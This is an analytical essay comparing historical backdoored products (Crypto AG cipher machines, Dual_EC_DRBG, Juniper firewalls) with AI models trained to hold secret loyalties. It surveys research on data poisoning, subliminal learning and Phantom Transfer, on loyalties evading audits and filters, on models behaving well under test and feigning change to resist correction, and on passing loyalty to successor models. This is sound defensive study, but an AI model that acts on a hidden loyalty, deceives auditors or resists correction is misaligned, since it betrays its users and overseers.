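# Disanalogies between backdoored products and AI systems with implanted loyalties

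## Backdoored products and models with hidden loyalties: what is being compared

A backdoor is a feature, hidden from a product's users, that gives someone access to the product or control over it. Governments and criminals have put backdoors into cipher machines, firewalls and software updates. More recently, AI safety researchers have begun to worry about a related threat, an AI model that someone has secretly trained to serve a particular person, company or state. Backdoored products offer a long record of hidden implants in things people trusted, but how well we can judge the danger of such a model from that record depends on how alike the two are.

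An engineer quietly weakens a cipher machine so that anyone who knows the flaw can recover the plain text from the coded text with modest effort. A foreign ministry buys the machine and uses it to encode its cables. The ministry is not harmed until somebody intercepts the coded cables, runs the attack and reads the result. Whoever does this is the outside operator, the party who must act after delivery (for example, by intercepting messages, logging in or sending a command) for a backdoor to be of use. If the operator loses access to the coded cables, the flaw is useless.

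Now suppose a language model drafts documents for the same ministry. Somebody trained it to favour a certain arms manufacturer, but it usually drafts as well as any other model. An official asks it to write the technical requirements for a tender and mentions that nobody else will check them before they go out. The model writes requirements that only that manufacturer can meet. The manufacturer sent no message and did not know about the tender.

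The model in this second sketch has a secret loyalty. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, call the party it serves the principal, which may be a hostile state, an executive at an AI company or some other powerful actor. According to their own summary of the paper, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, somebody must have intentionally caused the model to advance the principal's interests, and nobody can have disclosed this to the operators, auditors, users and others whom it affects. If a developer's published rules tell a model to favour the developer, the loyalty isn't secret, and customers and regulators can argue about it. If a badly designed training reward leaves a model devoted to the chief executive, an example from *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, the loyalty isn't intentional.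 A rigged cipher machine is somebody's deliberate work, so a fair comparison needs a model whose loyalty was also implanted deliberately.

### How a loyalty gets into a model

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the instructions that determine what the program does. A backdoor in such a product is a piece of code or circuitry, and an inspector with the design and enough patience can in principle find it. A language model also has program code, but the code is fairly short, and the model's weights determine how it behaves. The weights are billions of learned numbers that the code combines with the input to predict the next word.

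Training sets these numbers, called weights. In pre-training, the developer's software has the model predict the next word throughout a huge amount of text, and after each prediction it adjusts the weights very slightly to make the real word more likely. Post-training adjusts them further with smaller, more carefully chosen material, such as example conversations that show how an assistant should answer, or scores that reward good answers. No one writes a rule into the weights at any stage. If some of the example conversations show the assistant favouring one manufacturer, training instils that preference by adjusting the same set of weights it adjusts to teach grammar and arithmetic, so an inspector who opens the file finds no line that mentions the manufacturer.

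Data poisoning means placing material in training data to implant a behaviour. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) divides it by how much access the attacker needs. Pre-training text comes largely from the public internet, so an outsider can contribute to it, but without knowing whether the material will survive the developer's filters or have the intended effect. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator succeeded by planting text in public code repositories that were used to train DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, which gave users a way around the model's safety rules. Post-training data is mostly private, so poisoning it usually takes an insider, but the insider can study the filters first and write examples that pass.

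An attacker could also use cruder methods. They could train a disloyal copy of the model elsewhere and swap it for the real one, which a developer can detect by comparing checksums of the weights. Or they could secretly add an instruction to act on the loyalty to the text that a company places before every conversation. That instruction would be in ordinary language, so anyone who can open the file could read it.

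### Activation breadth and action breadth

Kwon and colleagues classify secret loyalties by activation breadth and action breadth. Activation breadth is the range of situations that can activate a loyalty. At the narrow end, the hidden behaviour starts only in response to a trigger, which is a particular input or circumstance. At the broad end, the model looks for a chance to help its principal in every interaction. Action breadth is how much freedom the model has to choose its actions, from a single act fixed in advance to anything it judges useful.

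| Example | What switches it on | What the model then does |
|---|---|---|
| Password backdoor | One string in the input | One fixed act, such as adding a set flaw to the code it is writing |
| Narrow secret loyalty | A kind of situation that the attacker chose in advance | One type of act for the principal, in wording of its own |
| Password for unlimited obedience | One string in the input | Whatever the person who supplied the string asks for |
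| Loyalty without a password | The model's own judgement that the moment is good | Whatever it thinks would help the principal |

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models with a narrow secret loyalty to one particular politician. The models encourage users towards extreme acts, such as political violence or sabotage, when the user holds extreme views and acting on them would benefit that politician. Otherwise they behave as standard assistants, and black-box tests mostly failed to distinguish them from clean models. Lamerton and Roger define the loyalty as a shift in probabilities. When an activating condition c is present, the trained model is measurably more likely than the original to give answers that favour a principal A; when c is absent, the two models should answer alike. Here c is a meaning rather than a string, so two conversations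 that trigger the loyalty need not share any distinctive words. But the attacker still chose both the condition and the type of act before training, which keeps this example close to the password backdoor.

The last two rows of the table come from Davidson (2026), *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*. The password for unlimited obedience is hard to place on the two dimensions because its range of action is as wide as the model's abilities, but a person chooses what the model does. It works like a secret login and, like the cipher machine, needs an outside operator. Davidson considers it far less worrying than a true loyalty, though perhaps much harder to defend against. Davidson also describes a hybrid, in which someone has to supply a password to activate the model, but the model then pursues a hidden goal using its own judgment, without further instructions.

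Nobody has publicly demonstrated the kind of model in the last row, which matches the ministry's drafting model. Kwon and colleagues list as an open question whether current methods can produce a model that assesses its own activation conditions or picks its actions to suit the context. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models they knew lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme on someone's behalf, but that later models might soon have them. Much of the alarm about secret loyalties therefore concerns models for which there is theory but little experimental evidence.

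### A goal in place of an instruction

*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* (Joe Kwon, 2026) argues for treating that region as different in kind. In the backdoors that machine-learning researchers usually study, the attacker fixes both the trigger and the behaviour at training time. With a secret loyalty, the attacker supplies a goal, such as "advance X's interests", and the model works out how to behave in each situation. To do so, it must have some idea of who X is and what X wants, notice an opportunity, weigh the risk of detection and choose a suitable action.

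This changes what a search can find. Neural Cleanse, a standard method for detecting backdoors in classifiers, computes the smallest change to an input that would make the model assign each possible label. If one label needs a suspiciously small change, that suggests a backdoor, because a trigger is a shortcut to its label. A model that favours X in one conversation but holds back in the next because a reviewer seems to be watching may contain no such shortcut. Kwon would look for other signs, such as a model that treats one actor's interests as special, or traces of deliberation about acts it decided against.

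The distinction between reflex and reasoning is not sharp. Banerjee and Aarne observe that the same method of attack may produce either, depending mainly on how capable the model is. On that view, poisoned data that gives one model a crude bias could give a more capable successor a scheming loyalty. Kwon concedes in a footnote that a model might write out a goal and then act on what it wrote, which is partly a learned association and partly a plan.

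People also disagree about how hard a loyalty is to implant. In one experiment, about 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant a simple backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Kwon expected a loyalty to take substantially more. A commenter on the essay disagreed strongly, arguing that a model already knows who the Chinese Communist Party is, what it wants and how a covert supporter would behave, so one could simply tell the model that it is loyal to the Party and that an unexpected mention of bluebells is the signal to act. Kwon agreed that the model doesn't need to be taught this knowledge, but maintained that a lasting disposition to act on it is harder to instill through data alone than a link between a trigger and a response. Neither side had run an experiment to determine how much harder it is.

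If Kwon is right about goals, a rigged product may be the wrong comparison. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson and colleagues at the research organisation Forethought, compares a secretly loyal AI system to a human spy, who appears to serve an institution while working for someone else. A spy, too, has a cause and some discretion. But an entire AI workforce could derive from a few compromised systems, which has no equivalent among human spies. On the other hand, *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* points out that a human sleeper agent can think unobserved and leave notes at a dead drop, while a developer can monitor a model's written reasoning and close off its private channels.

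### Three claimed differences

Three hypotheses about products and models follow from these arguments. The historical cases and the laboratory evidence can count for or against each one.

A backdoored product needs an outside operator, while a loyal model may not. The ministry's drafting model is the simplest example of this. But *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* argues that a loyal AI probably needs continuing contact with its principal, because the principal's interests change and the model would be uncertain about them from the start. It would then have to recognise the principal by a password, a question only the principal could answer, or writing habits, and defenders could exploit any of these to pose as the principal. In Forethought's account of a coup, the principal can also act as an operator by ordering loyal military systems to strike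 at a chosen time. Malicious code that did its damage without further commands would also weaken the hypothesis that products and models differ in this way.

Experts can inspect a product if they have its design and take the time to read it, but they mostly cannot inspect a model. Inspection is hardest in a black-box audit, where auditors can only question the model and read its answers, without seeing its weights or training data. Auditors with fuller access can study activity inside the model, though Kwon and colleagues warn that it may not be easy to distinguish a loyalty to X from ordinary knowledge about X. Auditors may identify the attacker sooner from the training data, access logs and edit history than from the weights. They can also work from a list of suspects, which *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates at roughly 25 high-priority principals, plus 500 to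 2,000 more if every technical insider with access to training counts. Products can be hard to inspect too, since a ministry that buys a sealed machine may not have its design.

The designer of a backdoored product fixes in advance how the flaw works, and an operator often decides when to use it. A model with a hidden loyalty could decide for itself when to act. This applies only to models with broad activation, since a narrow secret loyalty has its conditions set for it. The difference could matter a great deal, because a model able to wait could behave well through every test. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* predicts that such a model would behave well during testing and use the time to pass its loyalty on to its successors.

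### The questions to ask of every case

Banerjee and Aarne open their report with an invented case that makes the questions concrete. In 2028, Chinese intelligence officers poison public code used to train an American coding model. The finished model writes subtle flaws into software, but only where it detects signs of an American code base. The officers use the flaws to get into financial, military and industrial systems. Researchers at the developer discover the attack nine months after it begins to spread.

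1. Who must act for the implant to do harm? The model plants the flaws unaided, but the break-ins wait for the officers. The outside operator is still there, one step further along.
2. Where does the implant sit, and could anyone find it there? The disposition sits in the weights. The poisoned files sit in public repositories, and the flaws sit in code that a reviewer could read.
3. Who picks the moment? The officers fixed the condition for planting flaws before training, and they choose the hour of the attack themselves.
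4. How long does it stay hidden, and from whom? Concealment time runs from an implant's delivery to its discovery by a stated party, such as a victim, a rival service or the public. Here it is about nine months, counted to discovery by the developer.
5. How far does it reach? Reach is the number of systems or people an implant touches, as distinct from the number it is used against. In the scenario every system updated during those months falls under suspicion, whether or not the officers ever entered it.
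6. How does it come out? The exposure route might be inspection, a malfunction, a defector or leaked documents. Banerjee and Aarne have the researchers make the discovery and do not say how, a detail that only real cases can supply.

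## Crypto AG: weakened cipher machines sold for decades

Many real governments bought weakened cipher machines like the ministry's. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption equipment to governments from the 1950s until 2018, and in 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought it. The CIA finished an internal history of the operation, which the owners came to call Rubicon, in 2004, and German intelligence officials compiled another in 2008. The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF obtained both, and the Daily Herald's *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries* reprints the Post's February 2020 article. Both histories treat the operation as a triumph, so they need some checking. The Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee, did some of that checking in its report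 *Fall Crypto AG* (2020). It accepted the CIA history as authentic but found errors in its details about Switzerland.

### A random-looking stream that repeated

The arrangement began in 1951 as a restriction on sales. Boris Hagelin, the company's founder, agreed with an old friend, the American codebreaker William Friedman, to sell his best machines only to countries that the United States approved. Other countries got older, weaker models that nobody had tampered with. Some American officials wanted to ask Hagelin to doctor the machines, but Friedman talked them out of it because he thought Hagelin would refuse.

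Hagelin's machines used gears and pinwheels, and by the mid-1960s he needed outside help to move to electronic circuits. The new machines would generate a long stream of random-looking characters and combine it with the message, one character at a time. The recipient's machine, set to the same key, would generate the same stream and remove it. Peter Jenks, an analyst at the NSA, the American agency that intercepts and decodes foreign communications, realised that a clever designer could make the stream look endless and random while having it repeat soon enough for the NSA's computers to break the cipher. In 1967 Crypto AG released the H-460, an all-electronic machine whose inner workings the NSA had designed completely.

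Repetition is so damaging because it lets an eavesdropper remove the stream. Suppose the machine uses the same stretch of stream, k, for two pieces of text, p₁ and p₂. An eavesdropper picks up c₁ = p₁ + k and c₂ = p₂ + k. Subtracting one from the other gives c₁ − c₂ = p₁ − p₂, the difference between two ordinary texts. A codebreaker can guess a likely word in one of them, see whether a readable fragment appears in the other, and work outwards from there.

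The flaw made the machines' encryption much faster to break, at times cutting months of work to seconds, but it did not give the NSA a secret login or make the machines leak their keys. Somebody still had to intercept the coded messages, from radio or later from fibre-optic cables, and then run the attack. The flaw was therefore useless against machines that nobody used. Nigeria bought a large shipment, and two years later the company's owners had still gained no intelligence from it. A company representative went to find out why and discovered the machines in a warehouse, still in their packaging.

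Anyone who knew about the flaw could also exploit it. From 1976 the signals intelligence agencies of Denmark, Sweden, West Germany, the Netherlands and France cooperated in an alliance called Maximator. According to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), its members exchanged the weakened algorithms so that they could all read the diplomatic traffic. The CIA's historians thought that as many as five or six foreign countries might have been reading the customers' messages. A secret loyalty would be harder to share, because a second intelligence service that discovered a model's loyalty to a particular general could not use it without impersonating the general.

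### Scale, and the customers who stayed away

The Post's article puts the number of customer countries at more than 120, while *Operation Rubicon*, by Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring, puts it at over sixty. Neither number is a count of victims, because the company always made at least two versions of its products, secure ones for friendly governments and rigged ones for everybody else. The partners argued about who belonged in which group. The Germans were shocked that American officials wanted to sell rigged machines to almost anyone who could be fooled into buying them, and that their targets included the NATO members Spain, Greece, Turkey and Italy.

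At times, including in the 1980s, Crypto machines accounted for about 40 percent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded and used for intelligence. During Iran's war with Iraq, American agencies intercepted more than 19,000 Iranian messages sent through these machines and could read 80 to 90 percent of Iran's communications. Bobby Ray Inman, who directed the NSA during the 1979 hostage crisis, recalled that President Carter often called to ask how Iran was reacting to the latest messages, and that the agency could answer about 85 percent of the time.

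The Soviet Union and China never bought Crypto AG's machines because they suspected the company's ties to the West. The operation therefore missed the United States' two most important adversaries, and American analysts had to rely on messages that other countries sent to Moscow and Beijing. A government can likewise protect itself from a foreign AI model by refusing to use it, but that would not help against a loyalty that someone had implanted in the government's own models.

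### Hidden from whom

The length of the deception depends on whose knowledge one counts. The table starts the clock at the purchase in 1970.

| Who found out | What they had | Year | Years since the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss federal police | An accusation by the company's former head of research | 1977 | 7 |
| Argentina | A belief that its machines had betrayed it to Britain | 1982 | 12 |
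| Iran | Suspicion strong enough to arrest the salesman Hans Bühler | 1992 | 22 |
| Swiss foreign intelligence | Reliable information about the owners and the weak machines | 1993 | 23 |
| Readers of the Baltimore Sun | Newspaper reports on parts of the scheme | 1995 | 25 |
| The general public | The owners' own histories | 2020 | 50 |

Even the starting date is debatable. Customers were buying the H-460 three years before the purchase, and by then the French, West German and other European services had either heard of the American arrangement or worked it out. The fifty years in the last row are also longer than the operation, since the company's owners liquidated it in 2018. Anyone who averages concealment times over many implants first has to decide which people the implant must be hidden from to count as concealed.

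Crypto AG's engineers had early doubts about their algorithms, which came from a mysterious outside body that managers passed off as part of a consulting arrangement with Siemens. The engineers could not understand why the flaws were so easy to spot, or why they were not allowed to fix them. In 1977 one of them, Peter Frutiger, apparently fixed the machines in Damascus without permission. The NSA complained that it could no longer read Syria's diplomatic traffic, and the chief executive, Heinz Wagner, fired him. A year later Wagner hired Mengia Caflisch, an electrical engineer whom NSA officials considered "too bright to remain unwitting". She and a colleague, Juerg Spoerndli, tested a teletype model and became convinced that they could break its code by comparing just 100 characters of coded text with the original message. Caflisch also designed an algorithm so strong that the NSA feared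 it could not break it, and the factory built it into fifty machines before managers noticed. They sold those fifty to banks and put the rigged algorithm back into the rest.

Wagner eventually told a few researchers who had found the flaw that the company was not entirely free to do what it wanted. They wrongly took this to mean that the German government was imposing limits, and they asked fewer questions.

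The owners wanted flaws that were harder to detect and someone with the standing to defend the algorithms, so in 1979 they recruited Kjell-Ove Widman, a mathematics professor from Stockholm. From then on, a rigged algorithm had to pass the usual statistical tests, and its weakness had to look like a mistake if anyone found it. In 1982, Argentina concluded that its Crypto equipment had helped the British in the Falklands War. The CIA history confirms that the United States had passed intelligence to Britain. Widman flew to Buenos Aires and said that the NSA had probably cracked an old speech scrambler but that Argentina's main machine was still unbreakable, and Argentina kept buying from Crypto.

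American leaders could also expose the operation by using the intelligence it produced. In April 1986 President Reagan ordered air strikes on Libya in response to the bombing of a West Berlin disco. He described on television the orders that Libya's embassy in East Berlin had received and the report of success it had sent back to Tripoli. Iran knew that Libya used Crypto machines, and Iranian officials questioned Bühler that year. In 1992 they arrested him and held him for nine months, though he did not know the machines were rigged. The BND secretly supplied the million dollars that the company paid for his release, and Iran resumed its purchases almost at once.

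Back in Switzerland, Bühler took his suspicions to the press, and the Baltimore Sun published its articles in 1995. They described meetings in the mid-1970s at which NSA officials posed as consultants from a front company but introduced themselves by their real names, which an employee wrote down. At least half a dozen countries then cancelled or suspended their contracts. The operation survived, and was finally confirmed when journalists obtained leaked German papers and a copy of the CIA history that the German side had received around 2005.

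Suspicions arose early and often but changed very little for decades. Customers had limited means of testing a machine, and the company had a plausible answer to every complaint. According to Dobson and colleagues, it often just sold worried customers an upgrade that was no more secure. Unlike these customers, the developer of an AI model can retrain or withdraw a suspect model. But a government that rents access to someone else's model would depend on the supplier's reassurances about as much as Argentina did.

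### What the Swiss knew, and what inspection achieved

The Post's article concluded that Swiss officials must have known for decades who owned the company. The Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation found that the knowledge had stayed within a very small group. From autumn 1993 Switzerland's foreign intelligence service knew who owned Crypto AG and that it exported weak machines, but only the head of the service, his successors and, at any given time, one or two colleagues knew this. The service wanted to read the machines' traffic itself, so it collected technical details, later with American consent.

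The service also kept the secret from other Swiss authorities. In 1994 the federal police questioned Bühler and twenty other people connected with the company, but only two could report any tampering. The police traced the owners only as far as a Liechtenstein foundation with West German capital, and the intelligence service told them it had no sign of foreign agencies behind the firm. The inquiry found no evidence that any defence minister before 2019 had learned the truth from the service. The company's managers believed that one of their directors had told the defence minister at the time, but the minister did not remember this and the committee could not settle the question. Swissinfo's *Swiss intelligence benefited from CIA-Crypto spying affair* reports that Philippe Bauer, a committee member, called the eavesdropping a service to the country, especially during a hostage affair in Libya.

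The inquiry also describes an attempt to settle the question by examining a machine. After the accusation of 1977, the police consulted the army's signals office, which advised them to obtain a suspect machine from abroad. This took until 1982, when a neighbouring country's machine became available. A year later the office reported that it could neither prove nor rule out tampering. It had found a mismatch between the circuitry and the description in the user manual, which was suspicious but not conclusive. The company's own engineers, with the designs in front of them, had needed far less time to find something wrong. (Mathematicians could study Dual_EC_DRBG, a later design with a suspected backdoor, because its specification was public.)

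Inspection worked better on equipment that the Swiss had bought for themselves. Swiss specialists found and repaired weaknesses in several types of machine, and every check confirmed that Crypto AG had never sold the Swiss authorities a weak one. But unlike ordinary customers, these specialists knew the manufacturers, could influence the designs, and had secret information from their intelligence service about which methods were weak. Even so, another Swiss manufacturer sold insecure machines to the federal government, including its intelligence services. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* identifies this manufacturer as Omnisec, citing the Swiss broadcaster SRF.

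Access to the inside of a cipher machine mattered a great deal, and access to a model's weights and training data should also help auditors of AI models. But Caflisch could follow a machine's design step by step and see where it was weak, while a model's weights contain no design that an auditor could follow in this way.

### How many people have to know

Rubicon needed many people. The NSA's mathematicians designed the flaws, Widman carried the blueprints to the company's engineers, and CIA and BND officers managed the business. A law firm in Liechtenstein hid the ownership. Every chief executive knew the truth, as did one member of the first board under the new owners. Motorola repaired faulty products knowing that it was helping American intelligence, and Sweden's intelligence service knew about the operation from the start. The owners also had to keep the secret from more than 250 employees.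 Nearly every route to exposure involved a person, whether an engineer who tested too much, an employee who took notes or a president who revealed too much on television.

AI could remove many of these people. Forethought's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups notes that even dictators depend on soldiers to apply force and civil servants to run the government, and that these people can refuse. If AI systems did the work instead, a leader would need far fewer willing helpers. This argument about seizing power applies equally to implanting a loyalty. Writing the poisoned data, getting it past the filters, running the training and checking that it worked probably now takes several skilled people, or one exceptionally skilled person with broad access. An executive with an automated AI researcher could tell it to do all of this without involving an employee like Caflisch. *ML research directions for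 preventing catastrophic data poisoning* says such attacks could become catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research.

The leading AI companies are all trying to automate their own research. But a company that has automated much of it may still employ people who look at training data, and one of them might notice an odd batch.

A good reply to the worry about shrinking circles is that the attacker has to tell the automated researcher what to do, probably in ordinary language and in enough detail to direct the job. If the company records its employees' conversations with its models, that instruction will be in the logs. Defenders might find it much easier to monitor what a few hundred people type than to understand everything a very capable AI system does.

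Logs are a serious defence if copies exist where the people who appear in them cannot reach them. When Hagelin fell ill in 1982, the CIA worried about the papers in his office. With his permission, a CIA officer posing as a historian spent several days going through the files, and he removed the incriminating ones. A senior executive at an AI company might be able to remove incriminating logs in an afternoon. But the CIA did not get everything. The employee's notes from the mid-1970s meeting survived and reached a newspaper, and Friedman's letters to Hagelin ended up in the library of a military college in Virginia.

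An automated researcher might also refuse. A human engineer who discovers a plot can go to the police, as Crypto AG's former head of research did. Similarly, developers could train their models to decline this kind of work or report it. An attacker would then also have to obtain a version of the model without that training, and could get caught doing so.

### Rigging the next generation

Crypto AG's products went from gears to circuits to chips and software, and people had to rig each new design. Every six weeks, Widman left the company's headquarters to meet American and German cryptologists, agree on changes and work out new schemes. This process could easily fail, as it did when Caflisch's algorithm reached production without being rigged and the fifty machines that used it were secure.

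Crypto AG's old machines stayed weak without further effort. Many governments never replaced them, and more than a dozen countries were still using the company's products in 2020. AI models are used for much less time. Developers update them after release and replace them within months, so a loyalty that stayed in one model would disappear when that model went out of use. To last as long as the weakness in a cipher machine, the loyalty would have to survive further training or pass to the model's successors.

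Whether an implanted loyalty survives training depends partly on when it is implanted. If an attacker implants one in the ninth month of a year-long training run, the remaining three months of legitimate training might weaken or remove it. The attacker could also train the model to protect its loyalty, for instance by pretending to have changed when it notices an attempt to correct it, but that is a second and harder task. Waiting until the end of the run avoids the problem only until the next update. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites experiments in which hidden behaviours persisted through safety training, so developers cannot count on later training to remove them.

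A model needs access to its successor to pass on a loyalty, and *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* regards this as a weak point for the attacker. A loyal model could help its principal in many ways that nobody would think to check, but it can reach the next model only through the training data, the design decisions, the weights, or the instructions and rewards that shape behaviour. Defenders can guard these few channels, but if they use AI models to do so, they need to be sure that the loyalty has not already spread to those models.

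The training data may be the hardest of these channels to guard. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues told one model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They threw out any answer that contained anything except numbers and trained a second model, the student, on the rest. The student was then more likely to name that animal as its favorite. The numbers had somehow carried the preference, though no human reader could have seen it in them. The effect almost vanished when the teacher and student came from different model families.

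Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it was fragile in other ways too. LoRA is a cheap method of fine-tuning that leaves a model's original weights W₀ alone and learns a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here B and A are thin matrices, α controls the size of the correction, and the rank r limits its complexity. In open models the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks, weakened at low and high ones, and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the text before the conversation. One student model mentioned wolves in 9 percent of its answers before training and 50 percent afterwards, but only if the test began with the same standard introduction as the training examples. Without that introduction, the rate never exceeded about 13 percent. A loyalty that depended on such details would be unreliable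 for an attacker who doesn't control how the next model is trained. These findings may not hold for every system, since Cloud and colleagues also saw the effect in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning method.

A second attack, described in *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), is harder to dismiss. The researchers replaced the numbers with short answers to everyday requests, such as converting a temperature or explaining a technical term. They told the teacher, one of Google's Gemma models, to love a target such as the United Kingdom and to keep its answers brief. They then removed every answer that matched any of about a hundred patterns, such as "British" or "Parliament", or in which another AI model detected any fondness for the target. The remaining answers looked like a dataset for teaching a model to be concise, but student models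 from several other families still picked up the preference.

The researchers then gave the defenders more help than any real defender would have. In one test, they told an AI judge exactly how the attack worked and what the target was, and had it filter the data again. In another, they had a model rewrite every answer. When the researchers removed only a random tenth of the data, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 named the United Kingdom as its favourite in 50 percent of test answers. The figure was 56 percent after the judge's filtering and 44 percent after the rewriting. None of the main filters caught more than 6 percent of the poisoned examples. The researchers do not know which features of the text carry the preference. They suspect that models learn similar associations between wording styles and subjects, which would explain why the preference still transfers after a rewrite and between model families.

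How far the experiment applies to successor models depends partly on the amount of poisoned data. About 250 poisoned documents can plant a simple backdoor whatever the size of the dataset, but Phantom Transfer depended on the proportion of poisoned examples, and in most of the tests every example was poisoned. An outsider who slips a few pages into a huge body of text would probably achieve nothing this way, but a loyal model that a developer trusts to write its successor's whole training set would be much more likely to succeed.

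The teacher model was also following an instruction, not passing on a secret loyalty of its own. Researchers chose the target, wrote the instruction and ran the training, much as the NSA's mathematicians prepared each new flaw for Crypto AG. One teacher, GPT-4.1, failed to produce an effective dataset in favour of Stalin, and Draganov and colleagues suggest that its safety training may have kept it from adopting the role.

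Auditors had more success with the finished models than the filters had with the data. When they asked direct questions, such as what the model's favourite thing was, an AI judge noticed something odd in every test of the ordinary attack and in 30 percent of tests of a clean model. The auditors did much worse when the preference depended on a trigger, with the student favouring Catholicism only after the user mentioned Ronald Reagan.

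All of this is still far from a secret loyalty, which takes more than a preference such as naming the United Kingdom as a favourite country. A loyal model would have to work out what would benefit the British government, judge whether anybody was watching, and arrange for its successor to do the same. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* calls the gap large and ranks whether harmless-looking data could close it among the most important questions in the field.

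The commenter who had argued that loyalties are easy to implant thought the gap might be smaller than it looks. The commenter cited a model that another team had trained to answer as Adolf Hitler whenever a question came in a certain format. The training data contained only harmless-looking biographical facts, such as the name of his dog, but the model had already learned the rest, including what Hitler wanted. Kwon replied that playing a famous character is quite different from reasoning strategically on someone's behalf. Draganov and colleagues' results are another reason for caution about the example. When they told their AI judge what to look for, it removed all the Hitler examples, although the same kind of judge had missed nearly all of the Phantom Transfer data. The Phantom Transfer data taught only a preference, however, and nobody has yet shown that a single dataset can teach a model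 a whole character and also get past an informed filter.

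## Dual_EC_DRBG and the Juniper firewalls: a backdoor found by reading the design

Crypto AG's customers bought sealed machines and had to trust the maker, whereas Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC) was a published American standard that anyone could download. Experts who studied its mathematics discovered early on that it might contain a backdoor. The case is good evidence that people can inspect a product in a way that they cannot inspect a model, although the experts' inspection did not settle the most important question, which was whether the standard actually contained a backdoor.

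### How one public number can give away the rest

Computers need random numbers to encrypt anything. Some serve as secret keys, which nobody must be able to guess. Others are nonces, which two computers send each other in the open and use only once. A computer has few sources of real unpredictability, so it collects a small secret from physical events and uses a pseudorandom number generator, a fixed procedure, to turn that secret into as many numbers as it needs. Anyone who learns the generator's internal state can compute every number it will produce from then on. A good generator's outputs must therefore reveal nothing about its state, as *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) explains.

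Dual EC has a secret number, its state s, and two public constants, P and Q, which are points on an elliptic curve. An elliptic curve is a set of points (x, y) that satisfy a certain equation and can be added together by a fixed rule. Multiplying a point by s means adding s copies of it. At each step, the generator outputs the x-coordinate of sQ and uses the x-coordinate of sP as its next state.

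Now suppose that whoever chose the constants picked a secret number d and set P = dQ. An eavesdropper who knows d can multiply the output point by it:

d × (sQ) = s × (dQ) = sP

This gives the next state, and with it all later outputs.

The same thing happens with ordinary whole numbers if we keep only the remainder after dividing by 101. Let Q = 5 and d = 7, so that P = 35. If the state is 12, the output is 12 × 5 = 60, and the next state is 12 × 35 = 420, which leaves 16. The eavesdropper sees only the 60, but can multiply it by 7 to get 420 and so the next state, 16. The eavesdropper therefore knows the next output, 16 × 5 = 80, before the generator produces it.

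In this toy version anyone could find d by trying a hundred possibilities. A real curve has around 2²⁵⁶ points, and no publicly known method can recover d from P and Q in a feasible time. The real generator also drops two of the 32 bytes of each x-coordinate, so an eavesdropper who knows d has to try 65,536 ways of filling them in. A computer can do this quickly, and the eavesdropper can tell which attempt was right by checking against a few more bytes of output.

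### What the critics could and could not prove

The NSA supplied Dual EC to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for the American government. In October 2004 NIST's John Kelsey asked Don Johnson, who had presented the design at a workshop, where the constant Q came from. Johnson replied that it was in essence the public key for some random private key. Q could instead have been generated so that nobody had such a key, but Johnson wrote that the NSA had blocked this idea and that he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. According to Bernstein and colleagues, two people at the company Certicom had worked out the attack by January 2005, and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft reported it to a standards committee the same year. The NSA answered that it had generated the constants "in a secure, classified way". NIST adopted the standard in June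 2006.

Ferguson and his colleague Dan Shumow demonstrated the attack publicly in August 2007. They didn't know the d behind the official constants, so they chose their own d and replaced the official Q with one calculated to match. In every trial, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the generator's state. They stated in their slides, *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, that they were not accusing NIST of deliberately planting a backdoor and did not know whether the designer knew d.

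The number of points on the curve is prime, so for any P and Q there is some number d that connects them. This d would exist even if an honest designer had picked Q at random, but the designer wouldn't know it. Outsiders could therefore prove that a backdoor was possible, but they couldn't tell from the design whether anyone knew d. NIST took advantage of this uncertainty. It told the security writer Bruce Schneier that it had no evidence that anyone had, or would ever have, the secret numbers, and it kept the algorithm.

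The missing evidence came in September 2013, when newspapers reported on files leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. Classified memos among them appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. By then dozens of commercial software libraries included Dual EC, and one sold by RSA Security used it as the default generator. That December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made it the default. NIST (2014) removed Dual EC from its draft guidance, citing its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence, and NIST (2015) completed the revision without it. In *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, Kelsey (2015) conceded that there had been many reasons to reject or modify the design. But Heninger notes in *Special Request* that there is still no way to prove from the standard itself that anyone had backdoored it.

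NIST could have removed the danger without finding out whether the NSA held d. It could have derived a new Q by a public procedure that left no room for a hidden choice, or made the generator reveal far fewer bits at each step. This sort of remedy would be valuable for AI models too, because it does not depend on anyone detecting the implant.

### Juniper and the replaced constant

Juniper Networks sold firewalls that also encrypted traffic between an organisation's offices. In October 2008 it added Dual EC, with its own Q, to ScreenOS, the software that ran the firewalls. The company has never explained how it generated this Q. Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers*, a 2021 investigation, cites employees who said that the Pentagon had tied some future contracts to the use of Dual EC and that some of Juniper's engineers were uneasy about it.

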